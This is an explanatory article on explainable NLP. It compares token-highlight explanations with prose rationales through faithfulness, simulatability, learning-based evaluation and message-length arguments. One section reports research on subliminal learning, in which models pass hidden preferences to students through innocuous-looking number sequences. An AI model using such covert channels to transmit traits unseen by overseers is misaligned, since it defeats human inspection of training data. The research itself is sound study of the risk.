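# Comparing natural-language explanations with highlighted-token explanations

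## What are the two kinds of explanation, and why is it hard to compare them?

Text classifiers and language models produce outputs, such as labels or answers, through computations too large for a person to follow. Researchers in explainable natural language processing therefore produce explanations of individual outputs, mostly in one of two formats. A highlight explanation, also called an "extractive rationale" or "evidence", marks some of the input tokens (words or pieces of words) as important to the output. A natural-language explanation, also called a "free-text rationale", gives a reason for the output in prose, usually in a sentence or two. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) reviews 65 datasets of human explanations and sorts them into these two formats and a third group of structured explanations, such as chains of facts.

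### One review, explained twice

Suppose a classifier labels a 200-token film review negative. The reviewer admires the photography but complains at length about the story and the leading actor. An attribution method scores each input token by its importance to the output, and the 20 highest-scoring tokens become the highlight. They might include "tedious", "wooden" and "unfortunately", as well as less obvious tokens such as "hours". A natural-language explanation of the same label might read, "The reviewer likes the photography, but the tedious plot and the wooden lead performance outweigh it."

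Some attribution methods delete or mask a token and measure how much the output changes. Others use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's numerical representation. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour on altered copies of the input. The highlighted tokens depend heavily on the method. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compared the top 10% of tokens that seven methods selected for a sentiment classifier, which would be 20 tokens in the review above. The two most similar methods shared 49% of their tokens. LIME shared between 11% and 16% with each of the others, while a random selection would share 10%.

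Prose explanations usually come from a language model that has learned to write them. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a model on human explanations to output a label and then a reason for it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes other systems that write the explanation first and infer the label from it. This kind of training does not ensure that the explanation reflects how the model computed the label, and Narang and colleagues warned that their model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. An attribution score, by contrast, is calculated from the model itself, though the calculation may summarise the model badly.

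### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Suppose the classifier reacts almost entirely to the word "unfortunately". The sentence about the plot and the lead is then plausible but unfaithful. A highlight on "unfortunately" alone is faithful, though it looks odd. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that sounds right but is wrong about the model. They argued that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also wanted researchers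 to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation leaves something out.

A third criterion, simulatability, is the degree to which explanations help someone predict what the model will output. *Evaluating Explanations* describes the setting in terms of a teacher and a student. The teacher is the model whose decisions need explaining, and the student is the person or second model that tries to predict them. Pruthi and colleagues illustrate it with graduate admissions: an applicant studies past applications and their outcomes to work out what the committee will do next, and comments from the committee on those past cases ought to help. Simulation accuracy is the share of inputs on which the student's prediction matches the teacher's output:

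A(f_S, f_T) = E_x [ 1{ f_S(x) = f_T(x) } ]

Here f_S(x) is the student's prediction on input x, f_T(x) is the teacher's output, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so a student should copy the teacher's mistakes too. The simulatability gain is simulation accuracy with explanations minus simulation accuracy without them. If a student matches the film-review classifier on 850 of 1,000 new reviews without explanations and on 880 with them, the gain is 3 percentage points.

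Simulatability is an appealing way to compare formats because its definition does not specify what an explanation looks like. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) applies it to attributions, prose rationales and explanations based on concepts inside the model. Simulatability also differs from user preference. In the user tests in Hase and Bansal's *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), subjective ratings of explanation quality did not predict how well the explanations helped people simulate a model.

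An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though none of the highlights would accurately describe its reasoning.

### What each format can express

A highlight contains only parts of the input. Tan (2021), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, classed highlights as "evidence" and argued that evidence alone does not explain, because it leaves out how the marked words lead to the label. In the film review, the prose sentence depends on the complaints outweighing the praise, but the 20 highlighted tokens do not include that relation.

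Tan contrasted evidence with mechanisms and procedures, both of which prose can convey. To support the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, an explanation of the mechanism can state that "it" in the second sentence refers to the album and that the date modifies "released", whereas the highlight contains only the two sentences. A procedure is something a reader could apply to new cases, such as the rule that two people are married if the words "and his wife" appear between their names.

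Prose can also bring in facts from outside the input. Wiegreffe and Marasović give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The premise describes a race dog running on a track, the hypothesis describes it running around its yard, and the label is contradiction. The written explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." No selection of words from the two sentences contains that fact. Narang and colleagues made the same point with a sentence about a city government that denied protesters a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" means the government because governments sometimes fear violence from protesters and not the other way round, a reason the sentence doesn't state. The difference also affects model design, since Wiegreffe, Marasović and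 Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, found that pipeline models, an established way to get faithful highlights on extraction tasks, work less well on reasoning tasks that need free text.

Annotators can highlight the same words for different reasons, which only their written explanations reveal. In one item from *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations* (Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe, 2023), the premise mentions a metaphor and the hypothesis a simile. Three annotators highlighted exactly those two words but chose three different labels. One said that all metaphors are similes, another that the two are different but the writer might have produced both, and the third that they are different and so the hypothesis is false.

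Some newer highlight methods narrow the gap by scoring pairs of tokens or phrases. In Sun's fact-checking example, such a method might link "USA" in one part of the input to "California" in another. The pair shows that a relation mattered, but a reader still has to guess which one.

Highlights have the advantage of showing exact locations. If "tedious" occurs twice in the review, the highlight shows which occurrence counted, while the prose sentence does not. The underlying scores also rank every token, including ones a writer wouldn't think to mention, such as "hours". A sentence listing 200 positions and scores would be impractical to read. Prose explanations are also often less informative than they could be. Tan found explanations in e-SNLI, a large inference dataset with human-written reasons, that merely repeat the hypothesis. Readers seem to want both kinds. In *Leveraging Mental Models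 for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, participants valued highlights for quick reading, and several proposed combining them with a narrative.

The two formats do not seem to carry the same content, even when one person produces both for the same decision. Jiang and colleagues collected at least ten annotations for each of 122 inference items. Each annotator chose one or more labels, wrote an explanation and highlighted the words most important to it. On average, the written explanations mention 57% of the words that the same annotator had highlighted. Part of the shortfall is noise, because the interface let annotators highlight whole clauses when they discussed only a few words, and a paraphrase of a highlighted word counts as a miss. But the instructions told annotators to highlight the words their explanations referred to, so it is hard to attribute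 such a low figure to carelessness alone. The figure is for people explaining their own labels, and the gap for a model could be larger or smaller.

In *e-SNLI*, the two kinds of explanation overlap partly by design. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had annotators highlight words first and then write an explanation, which had to reuse at least half of the highlighted words. They also required the explanation to include some words that weren't highlighted, because they believed a correct explanation has to state the link between the key words.

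### Measures that stay within one format

The usual measures for highlights come from *ERASER*, a benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019). Its plausibility measures compare the model's highlight with a human one. If a person marked 30 tokens of the film review and the model marked 20, with 12 in common, precision is 12/20, recall is 12/30, and the token F1 score, which combines the two, is 0.48.

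Its faithfulness measures alter the input and run the model again. Let m(x)_j be the probability that model m gives to its predicted class j on input x, and let r be the highlighted tokens:

comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the highlighted tokens are deleted from the input, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain, so a low value is good. Suppose the classifier gives the full review a 0.95 probability of being negative, the 180 tokens left after deletion 0.55, and the 20 highlighted tokens alone 0.90. Comprehensiveness is then 0.40 and sufficiency 0.05. These numbers need careful interpretation even for highlights. Pruthi and colleagues object that text with tokens deleted is unlike anything the model was trained on, and *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*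 (2020) reports that highlights made by people do not necessarily score well on either test, so a model's highlights can resemble human ones and still score badly.

None of this works for the prose sentence. As Sun points out, its words are not a subset of the review, so there is nothing to delete. Feeding the sentence to the classifier in place of the 20 tokens would not be a good test of sufficiency, because "tedious" and "wooden" would probably make it read as negative whatever the review contained. A false explanation about tedious music would score just as well. Token F1 has a similar problem, because "the" and "but" in the sentence match the review in dozens of places. DeYoung and colleagues included only highlights in ERASER, leaving out the written explanations that come with two of its seven datasets, e-SNLI and the commonsense question set CoS-E.

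Prose explanations have their own tests of faithfulness. A common one inserts a word into the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. To measure overall quality, researchers have mostly borrowed text-similarity scores from machine translation and summarisation. BLEU, the best known, counts the short word sequences that a generated text shares with reference texts. It needs sentences, so a list of 20 scattered tokens would score badly for having no grammar. It is also a poor guide to the quality of prose explanations. Camburu and colleagues' model scored 22.40 against human explanations, almost the same as the 22.51 that human explanations scored against each other. But when they read the model's output for the first 100 test items, they found that only about 35% of the explanations for correctly labelled items were correct. They concluded that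 BLEU was unreliable for the task, and the survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that text-similarity scores often correlate poorly with human judgements.

Narang and colleagues' model produced both formats, so the mismatch can be seen within a single model. The last column gives the percentage of 100 explanations that at least three of five raters accepted as supporting the predicted label.

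| Dataset | Format | Automatic score | Accepted by raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | prose | BLEU 33.7 | 90% |
| CoS-E | prose | BLEU 5.17 | 30% |
| Movie Reviews | highlight | token F1 31.5 | 94% |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | highlight | token F1 76.9 | 50% |

The scores of 33.7 and 31.5 are similar but unrelated. Of the two highlight datasets, the one with the higher F1 has the lower human rating. The human ratings come closest to a common scale, because raters answered the same question about both formats. However, raters saw highlighted passages one at a time, so missing an important passage didn't lower the model's rating. They were also judging plausibility, and the tasks differed.

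### The problem as Pruthi and colleagues stated it

Simulatability is the criterion that still applies when the format of an explanation changes, and Pruthi and colleagues built their evaluation on it. They score explanations by the simulatability gain of a student that sees them in training but not at test time. However, every explanation in their experiments was either a highlight or converted into one. In their limitations section, they called for work on comparing explanations of different formats, with natural-language explanations against the top-scoring tokens as the leading example. They also mentioned comparing two methods that both produce prose. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) still describes comparing explanation types as a central evaluation challenge.

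One of two demands Pruthi and colleagues made of any such comparison is that the explanations "communicate comparable bits of information". For highlights, they met this demand by having every attribution method mark the same percentage of tokens. It is not obvious how to apply such a quota to prose. The 20 tokens are selected from 200 positions in a text the student already has, while the 16 words of the sentence come from the whole English vocabulary and may bring in facts from outside the text. One possible common unit is message length, the number of bits needed to transmit an explanation to a receiver who already has the input. Without some such control, a student that learned more from the sentence might have done so only because the sentence contained more information. In the extreme case, an explanation could consist of all the teacher's internal weights, which Pruthi and colleagues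 noted would allow perfect simulation, but no human reader could use it.

They also asked for learning strategies, meaning ways for a student to take in each format during training. Their students receive a highlight as a one or a zero for each input token, and the training procedures depend on that alignment. A natural-language explanation doesn't align with the input tokens in this way, so it needs a different training procedure. A difference between two students' scores may then come from the procedures rather than the explanations.

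## How does learning-based evaluation work when every explanation is a highlight?

Pruthi and colleagues introduced learning-based evaluation in 2020. The 2022 journal version added two attribution methods, two kinds of student and an experiment with people. In 2026, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* applied the design to a question-answering model.

### Two students, one of which sees explanations

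The method starts with a fixed teacher and n inputs, x_1 to x_n. The teacher gives each input a label, ŷ_i = f_T(x_i), and an attribution method produces an explanation of that label, e_T(x_i). These make up two training sets:

D̂ = { (x_1, ŷ_1), …, (x_n, ŷ_n) }

Ê = { (x_1, e_T(x_1), ŷ_1), …, (x_n, e_T(x_n), ŷ_n) }

Neither set contains the correct answers. One student learns from D̂, and a second student of the same design learns from Ê. Both then predict the teacher's labels on new inputs, for which they get no explanations. In this notation, the simulatability gain is:

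gain = A(f_{S,Ê}, f_T) − A(f_{S,D̂}, f_T)

To compare two attribution methods, an experimenter keeps the teacher, the inputs and the student's design, and changes only the explanations in Ê.

### Why the explanations disappear at test time

If explanations highlighted the first token of every negative review and the second token of every positive one, a student that saw them at test time could match the teacher perfectly from the highlight's position alone. This is an extreme case of leakage, which Pruthi and colleagues prevent by withholding all explanations at test time.

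They were responding in part to *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), in which a second model, the "layperson", has to recover a classifier's label from a few words that an explainer picks out of the input. Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson together. On film reviews, this explainer sent 2.7 words on average, from which the layperson recovered 98.5% of the labels and human readers 96.75%. But on natural language inference, the layperson recovered 93.5% and people only 58%, their lowest score with any of the explainers. The two models had probably learned a code that people could not follow. Treviso and Martins had tried to prevent this by banning very common words from the messages and hiding the classifier's label from the explainer most of the time.

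Some later studies, unlike Pruthi and colleagues, also show students explanations at test time. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) give their students attribution maps during both training and testing. The best maps raised the students' scores by as much as 35.9 BLEU points, far more than any gain Pruthi and colleagues saw. But each map depends on the translation the student is supposed to produce, so it contains information about the answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an "oracle" setting and use the scores only to rank attribution methods. Other researchers show explanations at test time but adjust the score for this leakage.

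Withholding explanations also means that an explanation raises the score only if the student learns something from it that applies to other inputs. The score does not rise for a highlight that perfectly accounts for one odd decision but for nothing else the teacher does.

### How a student learns from a highlight

Most of the students are versions of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text and then adapted to a task such as classification. BERT computes each token's representation as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, using weights called attention. It also adds a special token at the start of the text, and the classifier predicts the label from that token's representation.

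In attention regularisation, the student's training loss includes a penalty for attending to tokens outside the highlight. The highlight becomes a target distribution, α_exp, which spreads its weight evenly over the highlighted tokens and gives every other token a tiny constant. The student's own distribution, α_student, is the attention from the special token to the rest of the text in the last layer, averaged over BERT's parallel attention heads. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

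loss = label loss + λ KL(α_exp ‖ α_student)

KL(α_exp ‖ α_student) = Σ_j α_exp,j log( α_exp,j / α_student,j )

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper prints a minus sign before λ, but its text describes a term that reduces the divergence, which needs a plus. In a 200-token review with 20 highlighted tokens, each highlighted token has a target weight of 0.05. A student that attends equally to all 200 tokens gives each a weight of 0.005, and the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3. If the student puts 80% of its attention on the highlighted tokens, spread evenly, the divergence falls to about 0.22.

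The second procedure is multitask learning, in which the student learns to predict the highlight as well as the label. Its loss has one term for each task:

L = −Σ_i [ log p(ŷ_i | x_i; θ) + log p(e_i | x_i; φ, θ) ]

Both tasks use BERT's parameters θ. The parameters φ belong to an additional conditional random field, which marks each token as inside or outside the highlight and takes neighbouring marks into account. To predict that "tedious" will be highlighted, BERT has to represent the word differently from those around it, which may also help with the label. If the highlights are unrelated to the label, the second task should bring no benefit.

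Both procedures require the highlight to be a mask of ones and zeros over the input tokens. Attention regularisation turns the mask into a target distribution, and the conditional random field learns to reproduce the mask itself. An experimenter could get a mask from a prose explanation of the film review by marking the words of the review that also occur in the explanation, but "outweigh" would probably not be among them.

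### A fixed quota of tokens

Pruthi and colleagues kept the top 10% of tokens from each attribution method because annotators in an earlier project had marked about that share of the words in film reviews. They wrote that this quota also keeps the amount of information per example constant.

The quota gives every method the same set of possible messages, any 20 of the 200 tokens, but the student can still learn more from some messages than from others. A highlight that only encodes the label meets the quota but adds nothing to a training example that already includes the label.

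The cut-off also discards some useful information. With 500 training examples, students that learned from the teacher's whole attention vector scored 0.9 points higher than those that learned from its top 10%. With 2,000 examples, the difference was 0.1. Marking more tokens did not reliably help. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT-base students on 2,000 examples with quotas of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. With attention highlights and attention regularisation, simulation accuracy was 94.7%, 95.2%, 95.3% and 94.6%. With highlights based on the size of the gradient, accuracy fell from 92.8% at the 5% quota to 90.6% at the 40% quota. Attention highlights ranked first at every quota under both learning procedures, so their lead does not seem to depend on the choice of 10%.

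*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) compares several types of highlight and equalises the number of unique tokens that each type shows to the student, rather than setting a percentage quota.

### The sentiment experiment

Pruthi and colleagues first checked that students could learn from good highlights. They used film reviews in which people had marked the passages that supported their verdicts, and treated those verdicts as the teacher's output. With 600 reviews, attention regularisation raised a BERT-base student's accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%. Multitask learning did not help until there were 900 reviews. Students did worse as the experimenters randomly unmarked more tokens in the human highlights, with a correlation of −0.72.

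In the main experiment, the teacher was a BERT-base model that classified IMDb film reviews with 93.5% accuracy. Seven attribution methods, including LIME, explained its decisions. The attention method uses the teacher's attention weights. Gradient norm takes the size of the gradient at each token, while gradient × input also uses the token's representation. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. DeepLIFT and layer conductance trace contributions through the network's layers.

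Of the three control students, one got no explanations, one got a random 10% of tokens, and one got "trivial" explanations, which marked the first 10% of tokens in positive reviews and the next 10% in negative ones. The table gives the simulation accuracy of BERT-base students, averaged over five runs, for the controls and five of the methods.

| Highlights in training | Attention regularisation, 1,000 examples | Attention regularisation, 8,000 examples | Multitask, 1,000 examples | Multitask, 8,000 examples |
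|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5% | 94.9% | 91.5% | 94.9% |
| Random | 90.6% | 94.6% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Trivial | 82.8% | 93.5% | 90.6% | 93.8% |
| LIME | 91.3% | 94.8% | 91.3% | 95.0% |
| Gradient norm | 91.6% | 93.7% | 92.3% | 94.2% |
| Gradient × input | 91.7% | 94.7% | 91.2% | 94.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6% | 95.7% | 91.6% | 95.2% |
| Attention | 93.9% | 97.0% | 91.5% | 96.6% |

Attention highlights helped most. With 1,000 examples and attention regularisation, they raised accuracy by 2.4 points, to slightly above what an unaided student reached with 4,000 examples. Integrated gradients came second, and LIME made almost no difference. Trivial highlights, which would earn a perfect score if students saw them at test time, lowered the student's accuracy by 8.7 points, probably because they pushed its attention towards the opening of the review regardless of its content.

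Attention highlights also did best in the multitask results once the student had enough examples, which suggests that their advantage doesn't come only from attention regularisation acting on attention. They helped a BiLSTM too, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions and, in this version, has no attention mechanism.

The BiLSTM results are less reassuring because the control highlights also raised scores. In one setting, a BiLSTM student scored 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random highlights, and 77.4% with trivial ones. Neither kind of highlight contains information about how the teacher reached its decisions. The extra training task or penalty apparently stabilized a weak student whatever the highlights contained. Gains over the random control are therefore better evidence about an attribution method than gains over no explanation. The improvements of up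 to 7 points that Pruthi and colleagues report for BiLSTM students may owe much to this effect.

The teacher's high accuracy makes the scores harder to interpret. A student that ignored the teacher and labelled every review correctly would match it about 93.5% of the time. The student with 1,000 attention highlights scored 93.9%, so it could have made much of its gain by judging sentiment better. The evidence that students learn to simulate the teacher is stronger with 8,000 examples. To reach 97.0% agreement, a student must reproduce more than half of the teacher's mistakes, whereas 94.9%, the score without explanations, requires only about a fifth of them.

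*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* found a related problem with large language models as students. Given only a task description and the class names, the models matched the classifier on more than 70% of test items in several datasets, even though it was wrong on half of those items. They had seen none of its predictions, so they must have made many of the same mistakes independently. The paper recommends adding extra teacher errors to the test set, which makes differences between explanations easier to see.

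### Do different students produce the same ranking?

The results of learning-based evaluation might depend on which student is trained. Pruthi and colleagues ranked attribution methods using seven combinations of student and learning procedure, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average over the 21 comparisons was 0.52, so two rankings agreed on about three-quarters of pairs on average. The lowest value was 0.28, between BERT-large and the plain BiLSTM with multitask learning. Changing the settings of a single student affected the rankings much less, with an average tau of 0.95 across five versions of a BiLSTM with attention.

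An average agreement of 0.52 is enough to separate the best methods from the worst, but it leaves the order in the middle uncertain, so Pruthi and colleagues advise averaging over a varied set of students. The students also all received the same kind of mask, so their agreement doesn't show how stable a ranking would be if one explanation were a mask and another were prose.

Attention isn't the best method in every experiment. It still helped in *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022), which repeated the IMDb test with another model. With 2,000 examples, attention averaged over all layers raised simulation accuracy from 84.8% to 90.1%, while integrated gradients, which ranked second in Pruthi and colleagues' results, slightly lowered it. In the translation experiments by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, attention was among the best methods for one teacher. For another,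 on German–English translation, attention maps made the student worse under three of the four ways of supplying them.

The rankings also differ from those of the ERASER measures, with an average tau of 0.39 between them. LIME came first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, yet it hardly helped the BERT students. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that LIME scores well on ERASER because it works with altered copies of the input, much like the ones ERASER uses to score it.

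### The study with 30 people

Pruthi and colleagues also tested human students, dividing 30 crowdworkers into three groups that saw highlights chosen by attention, by LIME or at random. Each worker studied 40 film reviews with the teacher's labels and highlights, then guessed the teacher's labels for 20 more reviews without highlights. The teacher had misclassified half of the reviews, which were selected so that workers could not succeed just by judging the sentiment themselves.

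The groups averaged 69% with attention, 68% with LIME and 75% with random highlights. None of the differences was statistically significant, though the one between random and attention highlights came closest (p = 0.14).

The study was too small to detect effects of the size found in the model students, so this result cannot show that highlights are useless to people. Each test review counted for 5 percentage points of a worker's score, while the best highlights had improved BERT-base students by only 2 or 3 points. The workers also had 40 examples to learn from, while the models had at least 500. Still, the evidence for the method's central finding, the advantage of attention highlights, comes only from artificial students. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that people cannot learn a model's behavior from a few fixed examples, and they suggest letting people query the model with their own inputs.

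### Phrase pairs and their flattened version

The question-answering experiments come closest to comparing formats. They use QED, a dataset in which annotators answered questions from a passage and paired each phrase in the question with the phrase in the passage that refers to the same thing. For a question about who plays Mabel's voice on *Gravity Falls*, the explanation pairs "mabel" in the question with "Mabel Pines" in the passage, and "gravity falls" with "Gravity Falls".

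To use their standard procedures, Pruthi and colleagues flattened these pairs into a mask that marks every token belonging to any pair. They describe the conversion as "lossy", since the mask no longer shows which phrase goes with which. They also devised a third procedure that keeps the pairs. For explanation e with pairs (φ_k, π_k), where φ_k is a phrase in the question and π_k its partner in the passage, the student's loss gains the term

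−λ log( (1/|e|) Σ_k α_student[φ_k → π_k] )

Here α_student[φ_k → π_k] is the student's average attention from the first phrase to the second. If that attention is 0.1 for the "mabel" pair and 0.3 for the "gravity falls" pair, the mean is 0.2 and the penalty is 1.6λ. Raising the mean to 0.5 lowers the penalty to 0.7λ.

The table shows F1 scores, which measure the word overlap between the student's answer and the teacher's.

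| Explanation and learning procedure | 500 examples | 1,500 examples | 2,500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| Flat mask, multitask learning | 29.7 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Flat mask, attention regularisation | 31.2 | 47.2 | 52.6 |
| Phrase pairs, alignment loss | 37.3 | 49.6 | 54.0 |

With 500 examples, the phrase pairs improved the score by 8.4 points and the flat mask improved it by 2.3. Flattening the pairs removed nearly three-quarters of the benefit, although the annotators and the marked words were the same. With 2,500 examples, the gains were 5.0 points for the pairs and 3.6 for the mask, so the student could apparently learn more of the alignment without the pairs when it had more training questions.

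The teachers in this table are the human annotators, so the test is closer to ordinary question answering than to simulating a model. But the pattern also holds when the teacher is a model. Pruthi and colleagues used a version of SpanBERT, a relative of BERT, trained to produce both answers and phrase pairs. With 250 examples, the student scored 25.0 without explanations, 27.6 with the flat mask and 32.9 with the pairs. With 16,000 examples, the three scores were within a point of each other.

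This is a reason not to compare prose with highlights by first turning the prose into a mask. A sentence would probably lose even more than the phrase pairs did, because it can state relations between words and bring in outside facts.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of format, however, because the learning procedure changed along with the explanation. The alignment loss acts on attention from the question to the passage, while attention regularisation acts on attention from BERT's special token. The procedure can affect the result even when the explanation stays the same. With 2,500 examples, the flat mask added 3.6 points under attention regularisation but only 0.2 under multitask learning. That 3.4-point difference is larger than the 1.4 points between the flat mask and the phrase pairs at the same training size. Training on randomly shuffled pairs with the alignment loss would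 help separate the effects of format and procedure.

### Explanations that carry the teacher's weights

Even if explanations are withheld at test time, a student could copy the teacher's weights during training from an explanation that lists them all. Pruthi and colleagues suggest two ways to address this. An experimenter can restrict explanations to a form that people can understand, such as spans of the input. Another option is to average the score over students drawn from a distribution Pr(S), since weights that fit one network are of little use to a network of another size or design. In practice, they propose using a small, varied set of students.

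For highlights, the first reply rules out literal copying of the teacher's weights. A mask on a 200-token review holds at most 200 bits, so 1,000 masks hold at most 200,000 bits, while BERT-base has more than 100 million weights. But a student can learn something about its teacher without receiving all the weights, and training data that people can read may still carry signals they don't notice.

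In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models (the teachers) to favour a particular animal and had them generate sequences of numbers. They then trained other models (the students) on the filtered sequences. In 97% of runs where teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, the student came to favour the teacher's animal more than any control student did. The numbers are readable, but the preference is not visible in them, so a human-readable form does not rule out hidden transfer.

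The second reply is stronger. Transfer between two model families, Pythia and OLMo, succeeded in only 14% of runs. In those runs, the animal's probability typically rose by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 35.3 for identical models. Using a varied set of students would therefore weaken the effect but not remove it.

The experiment's setting resembles one in which a language model writes prose about its own decisions and a student learns to reproduce it, although the experiment did not involve explanations. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered natural-language text. Part of a student's gain from prose could therefore come from a teacher's influence that is unrelated to what the sentences mean, which would not help a human reader.

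## Can the two formats be matched by counting bits or words?

The simplest way to give two explanations "comparable bits of information" would be to make them equally long. Word counts are too crude a measure of length, because a written word is chosen from a whole vocabulary and a highlighted token only from the input. Message length, the number of bits needed to send an explanation to a receiver who has the input, accounts for this difference.

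### The message lengths of a highlight and a sentence

Suppose a code assigns the explanation e a probability q(e | x), given the input x. The message length is then

L(e | x) = −log2 q(e | x)

so more probable explanations take fewer bits. There are about 1.6 × 10^27 ways to choose 20 tokens from the 200-token film review. If they are all equally probable, the highlight takes log2 C(200, 20), or about 90 bits. A highlight that has to be one unbroken span takes only about 14 bits, because the review contains just 20,100 spans.

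A language model can supply the probabilities for a sentence by predicting each token from the review and the words so far. The number of bits needed to encode a token is the negative base-2 logarithm of its predicted probability. Researchers use language models this way to measure compression, as *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) describes. At an assumed average of 2 bits per token, a 30-token explanation takes 60 bits. The 16-word sentence about the photography and the plot has roughly 18 tokens with punctuation, so it takes about 36 bits.

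On these assumptions, prose takes fewer bits than highlighting. A 16-token highlight takes 77 bits, about twice as many as the 16-word sentence. To match the 30-token explanation, which takes 60 bits, an experimenter would have to cut the highlight from 20 tokens to 11 or 12. But if the prose took 3 bits per token instead of 2, the explanation would take 90 bits and the highlight could keep all 20 tokens.

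### Different codes give different lengths

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that a description is always relative to some description method. The table shows how much the choice of method matters for the film review. The figures of 2 and 4 bits per token, the list of 40 opinion words and the 7-bit scores are assumptions for illustration.

| Explanation | Code | Message length |
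|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | every set of 20 equally probable | 90 bits |
| 20 tokens | each token as likely to be marked as not | 200 bits |
| 20 tokens | receiver knows they come from a list of 40 opinion words | 37 bits |
| 20 tokens in order of importance | every ordered list equally probable | 151 bits |
| 20 tokens with their scores | 7 bits per score | 230 bits |
| 30-token explanation | language model that has the review | 60 bits |
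| 30-token explanation | language model without the review | 120 bits |
| 30-token explanation | all 50,257 tokens in a vocabulary equally probable | 469 bits |

A short highlight can be sent in fewer bits if the receiver expects highlights to be short. *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) builds this expectation into training with a prior that gives every token the same small chance of being marked. If that chance is 10%, our 20-token highlight takes 94 bits, close to the 90 in the table. A receiver who had the classifier and the attribution method would need no message, since they could compute the highlight themselves.

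A mathematical result limits the effect of the code, but it doesn't help here. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it. Switching from one general-purpose computer to another changes this length by at most a constant, which Rao treats as negligible for sufficiently complex functions. But the constant depends on the length of a program that makes one computer imitate the other, and that program could easily be longer than a 60-bit explanation.

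Scores add to the cost in a way that a count of tokens misses. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, study sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's internal activations using a large dictionary of features, only a few of them active at a time. For L0 active features out of D, with B bits for the strength of each, they give an approximate upper bound on description length:

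DL ≲ L0 (B + log2 D)

For the film review, with 20 tokens out of 200 and 7-bit scores, the bound is 293 bits. The table's figure of 230 bits is lower because it excludes the bits needed to encode the order of the tokens.

Using fewer items can make a description longer. In one of Ayonrinde and colleagues' examples, an autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 has 65 active features out of 25,000, and describing them takes 1,405 bits per token of text. A dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token sequence would need only one active feature, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits by their formula. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies the two terms in the bracket instead of adding them.) Word counts have the same weakness, since a single word from a large vocabulary can take more bits to specify than several highlighted tokens.

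### Equal length does not mean equal information about the teacher

Even with an agreed code, two explanations of the same length can differ greatly in how much information they contain about the teacher. The classifier's choice between positive and negative takes at most one bit to transmit, and a student in learning-based evaluation already has it as the training label. An explanation of 60 or 90 bits can therefore contain a lot of information irrelevant to that choice.

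Suppose the classifier's decision depended on only three of the 20 highlighted tokens. Including those three accounts for about 10 of the highlight's 90 bits, and the other 80 specify which 17 unimportant tokens are highlighted with them. Similarly, if a sentence has a thousand equally probable paraphrases with the same meaning, about 10 of its bits specify only the wording.

In Pruthi and colleagues' sentiment experiment, random highlights had the same message length as attention highlights under the simplest code, but only the attention highlights made BERT student models more accurate.

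An alternative is to count only the bits of information about the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) does this for highlights when testing whether a language model answered from the text it was given or from memory. It estimates how much the top five importance scores reduce uncertainty about which source the model used, then divides this reduction by the total uncertainty. At 7 bits per score, the five scores would take 35 bits to transmit, but they can remove at most one bit of uncertainty about which of the two sources the model used.

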